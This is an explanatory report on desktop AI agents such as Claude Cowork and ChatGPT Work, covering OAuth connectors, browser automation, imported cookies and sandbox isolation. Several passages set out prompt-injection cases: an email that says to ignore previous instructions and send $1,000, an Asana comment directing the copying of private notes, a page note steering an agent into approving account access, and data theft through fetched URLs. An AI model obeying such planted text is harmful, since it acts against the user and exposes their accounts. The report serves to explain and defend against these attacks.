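# Connectors and browser automation in desktop AI agents: permissions, untrusted content and the confirmation of actions

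## From a local folder to outside services

A desktop agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with a person's own files, apps and accounts. The user describes a result, such as a sorted archive or a project report, and the agent works towards it largely on its own. Anthropic's Claude Cowork is the main example here because it is the best documented product of this kind. Microsoft offers a similar product, Microsoft 365 Copilot Cowork, which it says can do web tasks in a hidden tab of the user's Edge browser. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work on July 9, 2026, and describes it in *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) as an agent that acts across apps and files and can stay with a project for hours.

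The word "desktop" now only partly describes these agents. Cowork started in January 2026 as a program that worked in a folder on the user's Mac. By October, most of its computation had moved to Anthropic's servers, and it could operate websites and read and write in services such as Notion (shared documents) and Asana (project tasks). Each new connection saves the user effort, but it can also expose the agent to text from strangers or let the agent's mistakes affect other people. Permission settings, automated checks and requests for approval exist to manage these risks.

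### How an agent works through a task

A language model on its own only produces text, so the software around it provides tools for taking actions. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, a structured request to do one thing, such as read a page or create a task. The software carries out the call and adds the output, called the tool result, to the text the model reads next. The model then writes another call or a final answer. Engineers call this cycle the agent loop.

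In *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic’s general agent*, published on launch day, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) gives a good example of the loop. He attached a folder of blog drafts and asked which recent ones he had not yet published and which were closest to ready. Cowork first ran a shell command to list text files changed in the past 90 days, which returned 46 files. It then ran 44 separate searches of Willison's website to see which drafts had already appeared there, and produced a ranked list. One of its suggestions was already public in a software project's documentation, which the searches had not covered. The list of files determined the 44 searches, which nobody had planned in advance. This ability to act on results makes the loop useful but also vulnerable, because whoever writes the text in a tool result gets some influence over the next call.

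In *Use Claude Cowork safely*, Anthropic sorts tools into two groups. Read tools fetch content, for example by opening an inbox or taking a screenshot. Write tools change something, such as by creating a calendar invite, deleting a file, running a command or clicking on the screen. Anthropic considers write tools riskier and recommends human oversight where the stakes are high. The division has little to do with how sensitive the material is, since a read tool can expose a whole mailbox to the model.

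A desktop agent can reach outside services through connectors or browser automation. A connector is an integration with one service that gives the agent a set of named operations, such as creating a page or adding a comment, using access the user granted by signing in. Most connectors describe their operations to the agent through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. Browser automation needs no such integration. According to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork*, Claude can open sites, read pages, click, type and fill in forms, by default in a browser built into the desktop app and otherwise in the user's own Chrome. Browser automation is more general than connectors but harder to supervise, because the effect of a click depends on the page, while an operation such as adding a comment to a task has a fairly definite meaning.

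### Where Cowork runs

Anthropic released Cowork on January 12, 2026 as a research preview for subscribers to Max, its $100 or $200 a month plan. The launch post, Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026), is mainly about a folder that the user picks, in which Claude can read, edit and create files. As extras for people who had "mastered the basics", Cowork also worked at launch with connectors they had already set up, and it could do web tasks when paired with Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension.

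Anthropic's *Release notes* describe that first version as running on the user's computer in an isolated virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Willison saw signs of this in the file paths. He then had Claude Code, the programming agent on which Anthropic built Cowork, reverse-engineer the app, and it found that the app used Apple's virtualization framework to start a custom Linux system. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, shell commands and any code Claude writes in a local session run inside the virtual machine. The agent loop, file reading and writing, and web page fetching run directly on the computer, under the app's own permission system.

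Cowork reached Windows in February, left preview in April, and came to the web and phones on July 7, with sessions running on Anthropic's servers. In mid-September, Anthropic began merging it into ordinary chat, so that any conversation can turn into a Cowork task.

In a cloud session, both the loop and the code run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that Anthropic creates for that session and destroys when it ends. The sandbox cannot reach private network addresses, and its outbound internet traffic must pass through a proxy that allows only approved destinations. If the task needs a file or the browser on the user's machine, the request goes through the Claude Desktop app there, which must be open and online. File access covers only the folders the user has connected, and each local call must pass a permission check before it runs. If the app is closed, the session continues without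 access to the computer. The folder limit does not apply to computer use, in which Claude clicks and types directly on the user's screen and can open, change or delete files anywhere that an approved app can reach.

On October 6, 2026 the cloud stopped being optional for individuals. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile* gives the terms for the Pro, Max and Ultra plans:

- New tasks run in the cloud. Anthropic removed the setting "Only on your computer", and users cannot switch back.
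- Tasks that a user had already started locally stay on that computer until they are finished.
- Scheduled tasks that a user had created locally move to the cloud automatically.
- Folders stay where they are. When a cloud task needs a file, Claude fetches a copy of that one file.

Anthropic points people who still want new work to run only on their own machine to Claude Code.

Organizations have more choice over where Cowork runs. According to Anthropic's guidance for Team and Enterprise plans, cloud sessions are on by default for Team plans, though an owner can turn them off, and off for Enterprise plans until an owner turns them on. When they are off, Cowork runs on each member's computer, with code in the virtual machine. An organization that applies Anthropic's configuration for American health-privacy law (HIPAA) to local Cowork cannot use the cloud version. However, the new version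 that merges chat and Cowork runs tasks in the cloud and has no local setting, according to a note in Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud*.

Other companies divide the work between the cloud and the user's device differently. According to an OpenAI statement quoted by Willison (2026), who thought it clarified little, ChatGPT Work runs in the cloud on web and mobile, while the desktop version can access local files and apps if the user permits it. ChatGPT Work also has a browser that runs in the cloud, whereas Cowork's runs in the desktop app and is unavailable when the app is closed, as MacStories' *Anthropic Introduces an In-App Browser for Claude Cowork* points out. Users instruct Microsoft's agent on a web page, and it browses on their device.

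### What isolation limits

A sandbox largely prevents the code an agent runs from doing harm outside it. If Claude runs a faulty or hostile script in a cloud session, the script runs on a temporary machine with no route into the user's home or office network and no lasting credentials to steal. Anthropic keeps the tokens that authorize connectors outside the sandbox and makes connector calls from its own servers.

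The agent can post in Asana without holding the Asana token. It writes a tool call, Anthropic's server makes the request with the user's authority, and the comment appears for everyone on the project to read, even though the isolation has worked as designed. Anthropic says that isolation limits where code runs but "doesn't limit what Claude reads or does." A cloud session can still read and act on email, documents in connected apps, web pages and connected folders, to whatever extent the user has allowed.

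The network settings have a similar gap. An administrator can restrict which internet destinations the sandbox may contact, but those restrictions do not apply to Claude's web search and web fetch tools, MCP connectors, or Claude in Chrome. Web fetch is separately limited to opening search results and addresses the user has shared. Claude can therefore still read untrusted web pages even when its code in the sandbox has no internet access.

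The move from laptop to cloud matters because it changes who processes the user's files and lets tasks run while nobody is watching. It has much less effect on what an agent can do in a user's Notion workspace, which depends on the access the user has granted.

### When an injected instruction can do harm

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker plants instructions in content that an agent will read, so that the agent serves the attacker instead of the user. In Anthropic's example, a user asks Claude to summarize recent email, and one message contains an instruction to ignore its previous instructions and transfer $1,000 to an account.

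Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gives the usual explanation of why a model would obey an email. The user's request, the web page and the email all reach the model in one sequence of tokens, the small units of text it processes, and models cannot reliably weigh an instruction by where it came from. Willison coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a form runs as a database command. He separates it from jailbreaking, where people talk a model into saying something its maker would rather it did not. With prompt injection, the user has done nothing wrong and may never see the text the model obeyed.

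Developers have worked on this since. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such instructions and scans untrusted content before it can affect the model's behavior, but it still describes the chance of an attack as "non-zero". Its safety guidance therefore also asks when an attack could do damage. Two things, it says, must be true at the same time:

1. Claude can read information from outside the user's trust boundary, meaning the set of sources the user considers safe and under their control.
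2. Claude can perform actions that could compromise the user.

The next sentence of the guidance is weaker: attacks "become more difficult" if one condition fails. This wording seems right, because a trust boundary is a judgment about sources, and text crosses it all the time. For example, a colleague may forward a customer's message, or a folder of the user's own files may contain someone else's PDF. Anyone who works with other people will find it hard to rule out the first condition entirely.

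Willison calls his version the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. If an agent has all three, an attacker can get it to fetch the data and send it out. Willison's list is about data theft. Anthropic's second condition is broader because it also covers harm that leaks nothing, such as an agent deleting a project or paying a false invoice.

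However, Willison's third part covers a route for data theft that the division into read and write tools misses. Any tool that makes a web request, even just to load an image, can send data out, because the address it requests can contain the stolen text. Fetching a page counts as reading under Anthropic's definition, yet it may reveal to the page's owner whatever the agent has been induced to put in the address. Removing every write tool would prevent many accidents but could still leave a way to steal data.

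The two accounts also lead to somewhat different advice. Anthropic tells users to match the agent's access and their own oversight to the risk they can tolerate. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, argues that the only reliable remedy is to remove one of the three parts, and that the outward channel is generally the easiest to give up. He held much the same view in August 2026, when Anthropic published strong test results for Claude Code's automated defenses. He wrote that he would love to believe the results, wanted more independent confirmation, and meant to work harder on running agents with no access to data or tools that could cause harm.

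### A status update in five steps

The example used throughout is a project manager who asks the agent to update a project's status. The agent reads the notes on the manager's computer and the project's tasks in Asana, and looks up a delivery date on a supplier's website. It then writes a status page in Notion and comments on each Asana task.

| Step | What the agent does | Link it uses | Kind of tool |
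|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads local project notes | Connected folder | Read |
| 2 | Reads 12 Asana tasks | Asana connector | Read |
| 3 | Checks a supplier's website in 4 browser actions | Browser automation | Read and write |
| 4 | Creates 1 Notion status page | Notion connector | Write |
| 5 | Posts 12 Asana comments | Asana connector | Write |

The four browser actions might be opening the site, clicking through to the order page, typing the order number and reading the date. Step 3 therefore mixes reading with clicking and typing, even though the manager only wants to look something up. If each task, action, page and comment takes one call, steps 2 to 5 take 29 calls, and 13 of those leave something in Notion or Asana that colleagues may read and act on.

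With access to only the folder, the agent could complete step 1 and not much else. It could draft the status page and the comments as files, but from notes that might be a week old. The manager would still have to export the 12 tasks, look up the delivery date, paste the page into Notion and post 12 comments by hand, which is most of the tedious work.

With only the local folder, much of the danger would also be missing. The agent could still encounter a hostile instruction in a document that someone else wrote and the manager saved among the notes. It could also damage files in the folder, but it could not post anything under the manager's name. Once the connectors and the browser are added, the agent reads text from outside the trust boundary on the supplier's page, and the tools for steps 4 and 5 let it act on that text where other people will see the result. Both of Anthropic's conditions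 then hold in a single routine task. All three of Willison's hold too, since the agent has read the private notes and the browser that fetches the delivery date can also send information out.

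## How a connector gives the agent authority in Notion or Asana

To post a status page in Notion, the agent has to send a request that Notion accepts as one the project manager is entitled to make. Connectors generally use OAuth for this, a standard that lets a person authorize one program to act in another service without giving it their password. An agent with the manager's password could do anything the manager can do, including change the password. With OAuth, the program receives a token, a string of characters that it attaches to each request as proof of the authorization. Anyone who steals the token can usually use it too, until it expires or the service revokes it.

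The Model Context Protocol (2026) specification divides the work among three pieces of software. The MCP server offers the tools and accepts calls to them. The MCP client, which for Cowork is Anthropic's software, makes the calls on the user's behalf. The authorization server interacts with the user and issues the tokens, and the service or a separate company may run it.

### Signing in

For the manager, connecting Notion takes a few clicks: choose it in Claude's directory of connectors, press "Connect", sign in at Notion and approve. Notion's guide for developers shows what happens behind those clicks:

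1. The client sends Notion's MCP server a request without a token. The server refuses it and points to a document that names Notion's authorization server.
2. The client generates a random secret and computes a fingerprint of it, from which nobody can work back to the secret. It then sends the manager's browser to Notion's approval page, along with the fingerprint, the client's own ID and the address of the MCP server it wants to use.
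3. The manager signs in at Notion and approves access to a workspace.
4. Notion sends the browser back to the client with an authorization code. For Cowork, the return address is a page on claude.ai, which Anthropic tells connector makers to register in advance.
5. The client sends Notion the code and the original secret. Notion checks the secret against the fingerprint and returns two tokens.

The secret protects step 4. Someone who intercepts the code on its way through the browser cannot exchange it for tokens, because the secret has not yet left the client. This technique is PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange), and the MCP specification requires clients to use it.

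The client sends the access token with every call, and the token currently lasts about eight hours. The refresh token lets the client obtain new access tokens for up to 180 days after the approval, so the manager may approve the connection once and not see Notion's approval page again for half a year.

Notion limits the damage from a stolen refresh token by replacing the token each time the client uses it. If someone presents an old token after a brief grace period, Notion treats this as a sign of theft and cancels the whole connection. The manager can also end the connection by disconnecting the app in Notion. Changing the Notion password or logging out of all devices ends it too.

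An OAuth token can carry scopes, which are labels for the kinds of access it allows. One scope might cover reading a calendar, and another adding events to it. The service decides how finely to divide them. According to Anthropic, Claude requests the scopes that the MCP server lists when it refuses the first request. If the server lists none, Claude requests those in the document from step 1. If the service offers a scope for continued access while the user is away, Claude also requests that scope to get a refresh token.

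Scopes can only restrict what the account can already do. In Notion, the account's own permissions are the main limit on the agent. Notion says that once the user approves the connection, the assistant can read and update content that the user can access in the selected workspace. A manager who only wanted the agent to look things up has therefore also authorized it to write, unless another setting prevents that.

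### From the tool list to a new page

Once the client has a token, it requests the list of available tools from the MCP server. The server returns each tool's name and a description of the input it takes, which shows the model what it can request. Notion's *Supported tools* groups the operations by purpose: searching and reading, commenting, creating pages, managing databases, handling files and planning time with connected calendars. Another group lets the assistant hand tasks to Custom Agents inside Notion.

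When the agent reaches step 4 of the status update, the model writes a call to the tool `notion-create-pages` with the title and text of the page. Anthropic's server adds the access token and sends the request to Notion's MCP server. Notion identifies the token's owner, checks that this person may create a page in that location, creates it and returns a result. Anthropic's server adds the result to the model's context, the text the model works from.

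The manager's laptop is not involved in this exchange. Anthropic explains that calls to custom connectors come from its cloud, even when Cowork is running on the user's computer. Claude may therefore be unable to reach a company's own MCP server that the manager's laptop can reach on the office network. The company has to make the server reachable from Anthropic's cloud, for instance by opening its firewall to Anthropic's addresses.

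A single result can contain up to about 150,000 characters, or roughly 25,000 words, so the 12 Asana tasks in the example would probably fit with all their comments.

The tool list can also change after the manager has approved the connection. Anthropic tells connector makers that they can add, change or remove tools by updating their server, without resubmitting the connector or facing a scheduled re-review. Claude picks up the new list the next time it connects. Because the approval page cannot show operations added later, approving a connector means trusting the company that runs it to keep the tools reasonable.

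### What the account can reach

The manager can look through a connected folder and move the payroll spreadsheet out before giving the agent access. A connector has no comparable visible boundary, because Claude inherits each person's permissions from the connected service.

The agent inherits the manager's permissions, so if the manager cannot open the board's private pages, neither can the agent. But most people have only a vague idea of what their account can open. Although the status update involves only one Notion page and 12 Asana tasks, the Notion connection covers everything the manager can open in that workspace. After a few years, that may include old salary discussions and drafts that a colleague shared too widely. The agent's search can find these pages in seconds, even if the manager has forgotten them.

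What the agent can read also changes over time, because Notion's tools check access at each call. If a colleague shares a page with the manager next month, the agent can read it from then on, and nobody sees a new approval page. If the colleague stops sharing the page, the agent loses access to it. Asana projects that colleagues share later work the same way, provided the connection uses the manager's own account. Other people can therefore widen or narrow what the agent can read without knowing the agent exists.

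On the Business and Enterprise plans with Notion AI, connecting Notion also lets an assistant search sources that the user has linked to Notion, such as Slack and Google Drive. Notion's *Security best practices* warns that opening such a search result can return the full item, including Slack threads, Drive files and emails, and that the client may then send this content to systems outside Notion. The search returns only items the user can already access in each source. Slack messages could still reach Claude through Notion, even if a manager has deliberately left Slack unconnected in Claude.

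Administrators can limit the connection in Claude or in the connected service. In Claude, owners of Team and Enterprise plans can let a connector read but block its writes for everyone in the organization. To confine the agent to one project's pages, someone has to change what the account can open in Notion or Asana, because the Claude setting restricts only types of action. Enterprise owners can also prevent employees from connecting services on the company's verified domains to Claude accounts outside the organization, such as a personal subscription.

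In Notion, only workspace members, not guests such as outside contractors, can connect an assistant. On the Enterprise plan, workspace owners can limit which clients members may connect, and organization owners can list and revoke members' connections through an administrative interface.

### Whose account the agent uses

By default, each person on a Team or Enterprise plan must sign in to the service themselves before they can use a connector, even after an owner has enabled it. Their agent then has the same access to the service as they do.

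Anthropic also offers auto-connect, which lets an owner authorize a connector once and gives members access automatically at their first login. Notion supports this kind of setup for Claude through Okta, a company that manages employees' sign-ins. According to Notion, Okta checks that the administrator's rules allow the connection, and Notion then matches the employee to their Notion account and gives Claude the same access that person already has. The employee never sees a Notion approval page. This saves a large company thousands of clicks, but it also lets an agent have access to someone's Notion account without that person ever having agreed to it.

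If the company removes a person in Okta, they cannot start a new connection, but their agent can keep working in Notion through an active one for up to eight hours. To stop it at once, an administrator must also disconnect the person in Notion.

Some custom connectors use one credential, such as an API key, for every user. The agent can then access whatever that credential allows, so an intern's agent might read documents that the intern could not open in the service. Every user's requests also come from the same account, so the service's records may not show which employee requested a change.

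Notion's shared credential is an MCP token, which workspace owners on the Business and Enterprise plans can create and which needs no browser sign-in. An administrator who checks only the list of members' connections will miss these tokens, because the list omits internal connections that the workspace owns, according to Notion's *List MCP client connections in an organization*. Where several people share one connection, Notion's setup instructions for the programming agent Devin recommend a dedicated service account rather than an employee's personal account. That seems sensible, since colleagues would otherwise get access to everything that employee can open. An administrator can also limit the connection's access by choosing what to share with the service account.

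A user or company adds a custom connector by entering the address of an MCP server. It runs on the same infrastructure as a connector from Anthropic's directory, but Anthropic has not reviewed it. Anyone can make a link that opens Claude's form for adding a connector with the name and address already filled in. Claude shows a notice that the values came from an external link, and the user has to confirm them. Whoever made the link chose the name, so the user has to check the address to tell whether a form headed "Notion" leads to Notion's server.

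Local extensions differ more fundamentally because they run someone else's program on the user's computer. Anthropic says they have the same permissions as any other program there. Neither the sandbox around a cloud session nor the choice of connected folders restricts them. An OAuth token might limit what an extension can do in Notion, but a malicious extension could read the manager's other files directly.

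Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* requires a client that offers one-click installation of local servers to show the user the exact command it will run and get explicit approval first. It only recommends running the server in a sandbox. These priorities seem reversed for ordinary users, because few of them could tell from a command whether a program is safe.

### The confused deputy

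A confused deputy is a program that an attacker induces to misuse its legitimate authority. The attacker does not need the user's password. The misuse is hard to spot because the service receives a valid request from a program it has good reason to trust.

The MCP guidance describes a version of the problem that arises during sign-in. Some MCP servers are proxies, which pass agents' requests on to another company's service. For example, a proxy might connect agents to a calendar service, using a single client ID for all of them. Once the manager has approved the proxy, the calendar service stores a cookie in the manager's browser to record the approval.

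An attacker now registers a client with the proxy and gives their own website as the return address. They send the manager a link that starts a sign-in for the new client. When the manager clicks it, the calendar service detects the cookie, treats it as the manager's approval and skips the approval page. The proxy then sends an authorization code to the attacker's website. The attacker exchanges the code for tokens and can use the calendar as the manager.

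The calendar service makes this mistake because the manager did approve the proxy, though not the attacker's use of it. A proxy must therefore keep its own record of the clients each user has approved, and get the user's approval for any new client before sending the user on to the service. Its approval page must name the client, list the access it requests and show where the tokens will go. The proxy must also reject any return address that does not exactly match the registered one.

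The July 2026 version of the protocol deprecated dynamic client registration, which the attacker's client uses to register in this example. The attack still works against a carelessly built proxy that supports dynamic registration.

Other requirements prevent one service's token from working at another. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), a client must name the server for which it wants a token, and a server must reject any token that was not issued for it. A server that needs to call another service must get a separate token and may not pass on the one it received. Without these rules, an attacker who took over an obscure MCP server that the manager had once connected might be able to use tokens from that server to open the manager's Notion or Asana. Even within Notion, a token for the MCP server does not work with the ordinary programming interface.

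A similar rule applies to the credentials a client uses to identify itself. The changelog of Model Context Protocol (2026) requires clients to store these separately for each authorization server and to register again if a service moves to a different one. Otherwise, a malicious server might get the client to send it a credential meant for a legitimate one.

Each company still has to implement these requirements. When the new version came out on July 28, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) said that support was still being rolled out across its products. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the protocol, notes that the authorization changes rely on ideas that OAuth systems have used for years. That is mildly reassuring about the design, and it suggests that remaining failures will mostly come from servers that skip a check.

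Even perfect compliance would leave a large gap, because the rules only determine which program may use which token. The model can itself become the confused deputy. Suppose a comment in an Asana task contains instructions to copy the manager's private notes onto a widely shared Notion page, and the model follows them. Every authorization check passes, because Notion receives a valid token from the client the manager approved and the manager may edit the page. For this case, Notion advises treating whatever the tools return as untrusted and having the client ask for confirmation before it changes content.

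### When the service mixes up its customers

Data can also reach the wrong people without an attack. A hosted MCP server typically handles requests from many organizations at once. Each connector in Anthropic's directory uses one OAuth application for all of Claude's customers, so the service has to tell them apart using their tokens and its own code. A bug in that code can send one customer's data to another customer's agent.

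An MCP server may give the agent a reference number for something the server is tracking, such as a half-finished workflow, which the agent then sends back with its next call. If the server does not check that the number belongs to the caller, anyone who obtains or guesses it can reach another user's work. The MCP guidance forbids servers from treating possession of the number as proof of identity.

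In June 2025, BleepingComputer and The Register reported that a bug in Asana's MCP server could have let MCP users in one organization see data belonging to another. Asana launched the server on May 1 and discovered the bug on June 4, so it may have been present for almost five weeks. The bug affected about 1,000 customers. The data at risk included task details, comments and files, limited to what the MCP users involved could access. Asana took the server offline, fixed the bug and restored the service on June 17. The Register reported no indication that attackers had exploited the bug.

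The exposure came from a mistake in Asana's code and required no prompt injection or stolen token. Even a customer who had carefully reviewed every permission setting could have been affected. Asking the manager to approve each call would not have helped much either, because a request to read the project's tasks looks the same before it runs, whichever organization's tasks the server then returns.

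## How browser automation uses the user's logins

Suppose the supplier in the status update offers no connector. To find the delivery date, the agent has to open the supplier's website as the manager would, and if the order page requires a login, it has to use the manager's account. The agent relies on a browser that is already signed in, not on a token from an authorization server, so what it can access depends mostly on which browser it uses and which accounts are signed in there.

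### How the agent sees a page and acts on it

A language model cannot look at a website directly, so other software converts the page into a form it can process. According to *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026), agents receive a text version of the page, an image of it, or both. The text comes from two structures in the browser. The document object model (DOM) is the browser's full record of the elements on a page, such as headings, links and buttons. The accessibility tree is a condensed version that browsers build for screen readers and gives each element's role and label.

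Playwright, a browser automation tool, can describe a web page to a model as text. In an example from its *Snapshots* documentation, the model receives a line for each item on a to-do list, such as `checkbox "Toggle Todo" [ref=e10]`. To tick off that item, the model writes a call to click `e10`, and the software finds the matching box and clicks it. An agent that works from a screenshot has to estimate the box's coordinates instead.

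Claude in Chrome can both read pages and act on them. The developer sshh12 (2026) read the extension's code for *Claude for Chrome Extension Internals (v1.0.56)* and counted 21 tools. One returns the page's accessibility tree, up to 50,000 characters by default, with a reference for each element. Others extract the page's main text or take a screenshot. To find a specific element, such as the login button on a crowded page, the extension can send the tree to a second model, which returns up to 20 likely matches. The tools for acting can open an address, click, type, fill in a form field, upload a file or run code in the page.

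Each of these views can contain more than the manager intended to share. By default, the tree includes elements not visible on the page, so the model may read text the manager cannot see. Screenshots capture everything visible in the tabs Claude is working in, and according to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, their contents become part of the conversation. If the supplier's order page also shows the company's bank details, the agent receives those along with the delivery date.

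The agent alternates between looking and acting. It might read the supplier's home page, click "Orders", look at the new page, type the order number and look again. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) examines how the page can change after the agent looks at it but before it clicks, so that the click lands on something else. sshh12 found that the Claude extension checks that a tab is still on the same domain before it clicks or types. That should catch a jump to another website, but probably not a new button that appears under the cursor on the same page.

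### What a click means

When the agent calls `notion-create-pages`, the tool's name shows roughly what will happen. But a click on a supplier's website might open an order, cancel it or agree to new terms, depending on what the site's developers programmed that part of the page to do.

The model has to infer an action's effect from the page. According to Anthropic's November 2025 guide, *Simplify your browsing experience with Claude for Chrome*, Claude interprets "Archive" in Gmail as removing messages from the inbox and "Share" in a document as giving other people access. These are good inferences on familiar sites. On an unfamiliar supplier's portal, the model can rely only on the wording and layout, which the site's owner controls.

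Limiting what the agent may do is also harder in a browser. An OAuth token can carry scopes, and a Team or Enterprise owner can block a connector's write tools. A browser session normally has no such limits, because the site built it for the account holder. Anthropic's *Use Claude Code with Chrome* lists Notion among the services Claude can use through the browser without a connector. So if an owner makes the Notion connector read-only, Claude might still be able to create a page on Notion's website in an employee's browser. To prevent this, the owner has to restrict the website as well.

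Clicks are also hard to label. In the version that sshh12 examined, the extension assigned each browser action a type, such as reading the page, clicking or typing, so a click that opens a menu had the same type as one that pays an invoice. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) proposes a partial remedy, which is to block clicks on elements whose labels include words such as "refund" or "delete" unless there is explicit confirmation. This works best if the agent selects elements from the accessibility tree, where the software can look up the label, and is difficult to enforce if the agent uses only screen coordinates. Such rules would also miss a payment button labeled "Continue". Anthropic instead has a model review browser actions before they run.

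The record of a browser task is also less informative, for similar reasons. A log of connector calls could list the 12 Asana comments in full, but a log of browser actions might show a click, a typed order number and another click. Anyone investigating a mistake would also need to know what the page looked like at the time, which screenshots can help show. Anthropic says its automated checks can see the latest screenshot and that it can keep a copy in its record of the check. That copy may also contain the bank details.

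Approving a new connection is a particularly consequential click. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) describes a user who asks for a summary of a web page where an attacker has added a note. The note tells the agent to complete an access review first by choosing the default positive option. Its link leads to a different site, where that option grants a service access to the user's account. Browsers stop a script on one site from reading another site's pages, but they don't stop the agent from reading the first page and acting on the second. In Notion's case, the connection could outlast the browser task by months.

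Some websites now provide tools that an agent can call instead of clicking and typing. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) announced in an entry dated August 31 that ChatGPT Work and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, can use these tools through a system called WebMCP. If the supplier offered a tool for delivery dates, the agent could look them up with one named call. The feature works only on supported pages in the desktop app's built-in browser, not through OpenAI's Chrome extension. It makes browser actions more like connector calls, although the user still has to trust the website to describe its tools accurately.

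### Why a cookie is as good as a login

A website receives each request separately, so it needs a way to recognize requests from someone who has already signed in. After the manager enters a password and perhaps a security code, the supplier's site sends the browser a cookie, a small piece of text that typically contains a long, random session ID. The browser stores the cookie and sends it back with every later request. The site looks up the ID and treats the request as the manager's.

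The site generally checks the password only at sign-in, so a copy of the cookie in another browser often works as well as the original. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* points out that such a cookie can open an account without the password or the second factor. When the manager's cookies are imported into an agent's browser, the supplier's site opens with the manager already signed in, and the manager stays signed in until the session expires or someone ends it. Some sites add checks, such as asking for the password again before a payment or when a session appears on an unfamiliar device.

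An imported cookie belongs to a session that the manager started personally, so the agent's requests may look to the supplier like the manager's own. With an OAuth token, which is issued to a particular program, the service can show the connection in a list of connected apps. The manager will not find the agent in that list if it uses the cookie.

### Which logins each browser exposes

| Browser | Where it runs | Logins available at first | How it gets more |
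|---|---|---|---|
| Claude in Chrome | The user's own Chrome | Every site where the user is signed in | The user signs in as usual |
| Cowork's built-in browser | The Claude Desktop app | None | The user imports cookies or signs in there |
| Copilot Cowork | A hidden tab in the user's own Edge | Every site where the user is signed in | The user takes over the tab and signs in |
| ChatGPT Work's cloud browser | OpenAI's servers | None | The user signs in through a separate form |

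Claude in Chrome requires the least preparation. According to Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork*, the extension uses the user's existing logins and is useful for internal dashboards, older systems and vendor portals that have no connector. If the manager signed in to the supplier's site this morning, the agent can go straight to the order page. It can also reach the manager's email and the payroll system if the manager is signed in to them, though the status update needs neither.

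Anthropic recommends using a separate Chrome profile without access to sensitive accounts. Each profile has its own cookies, so this would greatly reduce what the agent can reach, but it also gives up much of the convenience. The company's safety advice is hard to reconcile with its marketing. Anthropic's *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork* suggests using Claude in Chrome to work through an inbox or update a CRM (a customer database). The safety guidance strongly advises against using it on sites containing other people's personal information, which would seem to rule out most inboxes and nearly every CRM.

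Microsoft also has its agent work in the employee's own browser, where it has the same access as the employee. That includes sites behind the company's single sign-on, where one login opens many services. Cookies and credentials stay on the employee's device, which makes them harder to steal from Microsoft's servers. The agent could still misuse a session, because it works in the browser where the session is already open.

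Copilot Cowork keeps its Edge tab hidden and shows short progress updates such as "Submitting form" in the conversation. An employee who watches only these updates will not see a suspicious note on the page. The tab comes to the front when the employee has to solve a CAPTCHA (a test meant to tell people from programs), enter a security code or sign in again. Microsoft leaves the feature off until an administrator enables it, and each user must accept a notice before their first browser task.

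Cowork's built-in browser starts without the user's tabs, bookmarks or passwords. If the manager signs in only to the supplier's site there, a hostile instruction on the supplier's page could not get the agent to open the manager's email in this browser, although it might still get the agent to misuse a connector.

The quicker way to sign in is to import cookies from another browser. At launch, in late August 2026, Anthropic said the import left out banking, email and single sign-on sites unless the user chose to include them. By November 25, 2026, the company had apparently reversed this default. According to its *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork*, every site in the list starts selected, and the user has to clear the unwanted ones. Anthropic labels banking, email and sign-in provider sites and lists them first, which makes them easy to find, but a user in a hurry may still import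 cookies for the sites that the original default left out.

Email and sign-in accounts matter even when they contain little private information. Many websites send password-reset links by email, so an agent with access to the inbox could get into other accounts. A session at a sign-in provider may open other sites without another password. A manager who uses the agent to check a supplier's delivery date needs only that supplier's cookies and should clear everything else.

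Anything the manager signs in to inside the built-in browser remains available to Claude in later Cowork sessions on that computer. A supplier login used for October's status update might still be there in November, when the agent is researching something else. Cookie import is on by default for Team and Enterprise plans, and Anthropic says turning it off does not remove cookies that employees imported earlier. Those remain until they expire or the employee clears the browsing data.

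People who already use Claude in Chrome keep it as their default and have to switch if they want the built-in browser. Claude can also change browsers during a task. If the preferred browser is unavailable, Claude says so and continues in the other one. If a manager chose the built-in browser so that Claude couldn't reach their email, the task could still continue in Chrome after they close the desktop app. If the manager asks for a browser by name, Claude asks before switching. Asking every time would be safer, because the two browsers have different logins.

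OpenAI initially limited ChatGPT's cloud browser to public pages, with no passwords, password managers or payments, according to its *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* in July 2026. The company added sign-in for Plus and Pro subscribers on August 25. When ChatGPT Work reaches a login page, it pauses and shows the user a form. A separate review model checks the request and the destination for signs of phishing, in which a fake page collects passwords. The user's credentials then go directly to the browser on OpenAI's servers, and the main model never receives them.

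*Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature*, a MacStories review, reports that the new login step did not always work. The reviewer could not get it to work in Safari on a Mac, and some websites blocked the login. On an iPhone, the reviewer signed in to a site with a simple username and password, and the agent collected the requested data. On another site, the reviewer had to solve several CAPTCHAs first.

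OpenAI's form protects the password well, but cookies preserve the session after login, so ChatGPT can return to the same account in later tasks. Because the browser runs in the cloud, a task can continue after the user turns off the computer. Users can end ChatGPT's access to the account by clearing the site's data in the cloud browser settings. Anthropic offers similar protection through 1Password, a password manager that can fill in a login without showing the password to Claude. In both cases, the agent does not need the password once the site has accepted it.

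These designs therefore differ mainly in how many accounts the agent can reach, rather than in whether the model sees a password. A separate browser with one login exposes much less than the user's everyday browser. OpenAI also offers both options in its desktop app. *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* recommends the built-in browser for public pages and the Chrome extension for tasks that need the user's existing sessions.

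### When the agent uses the whole screen

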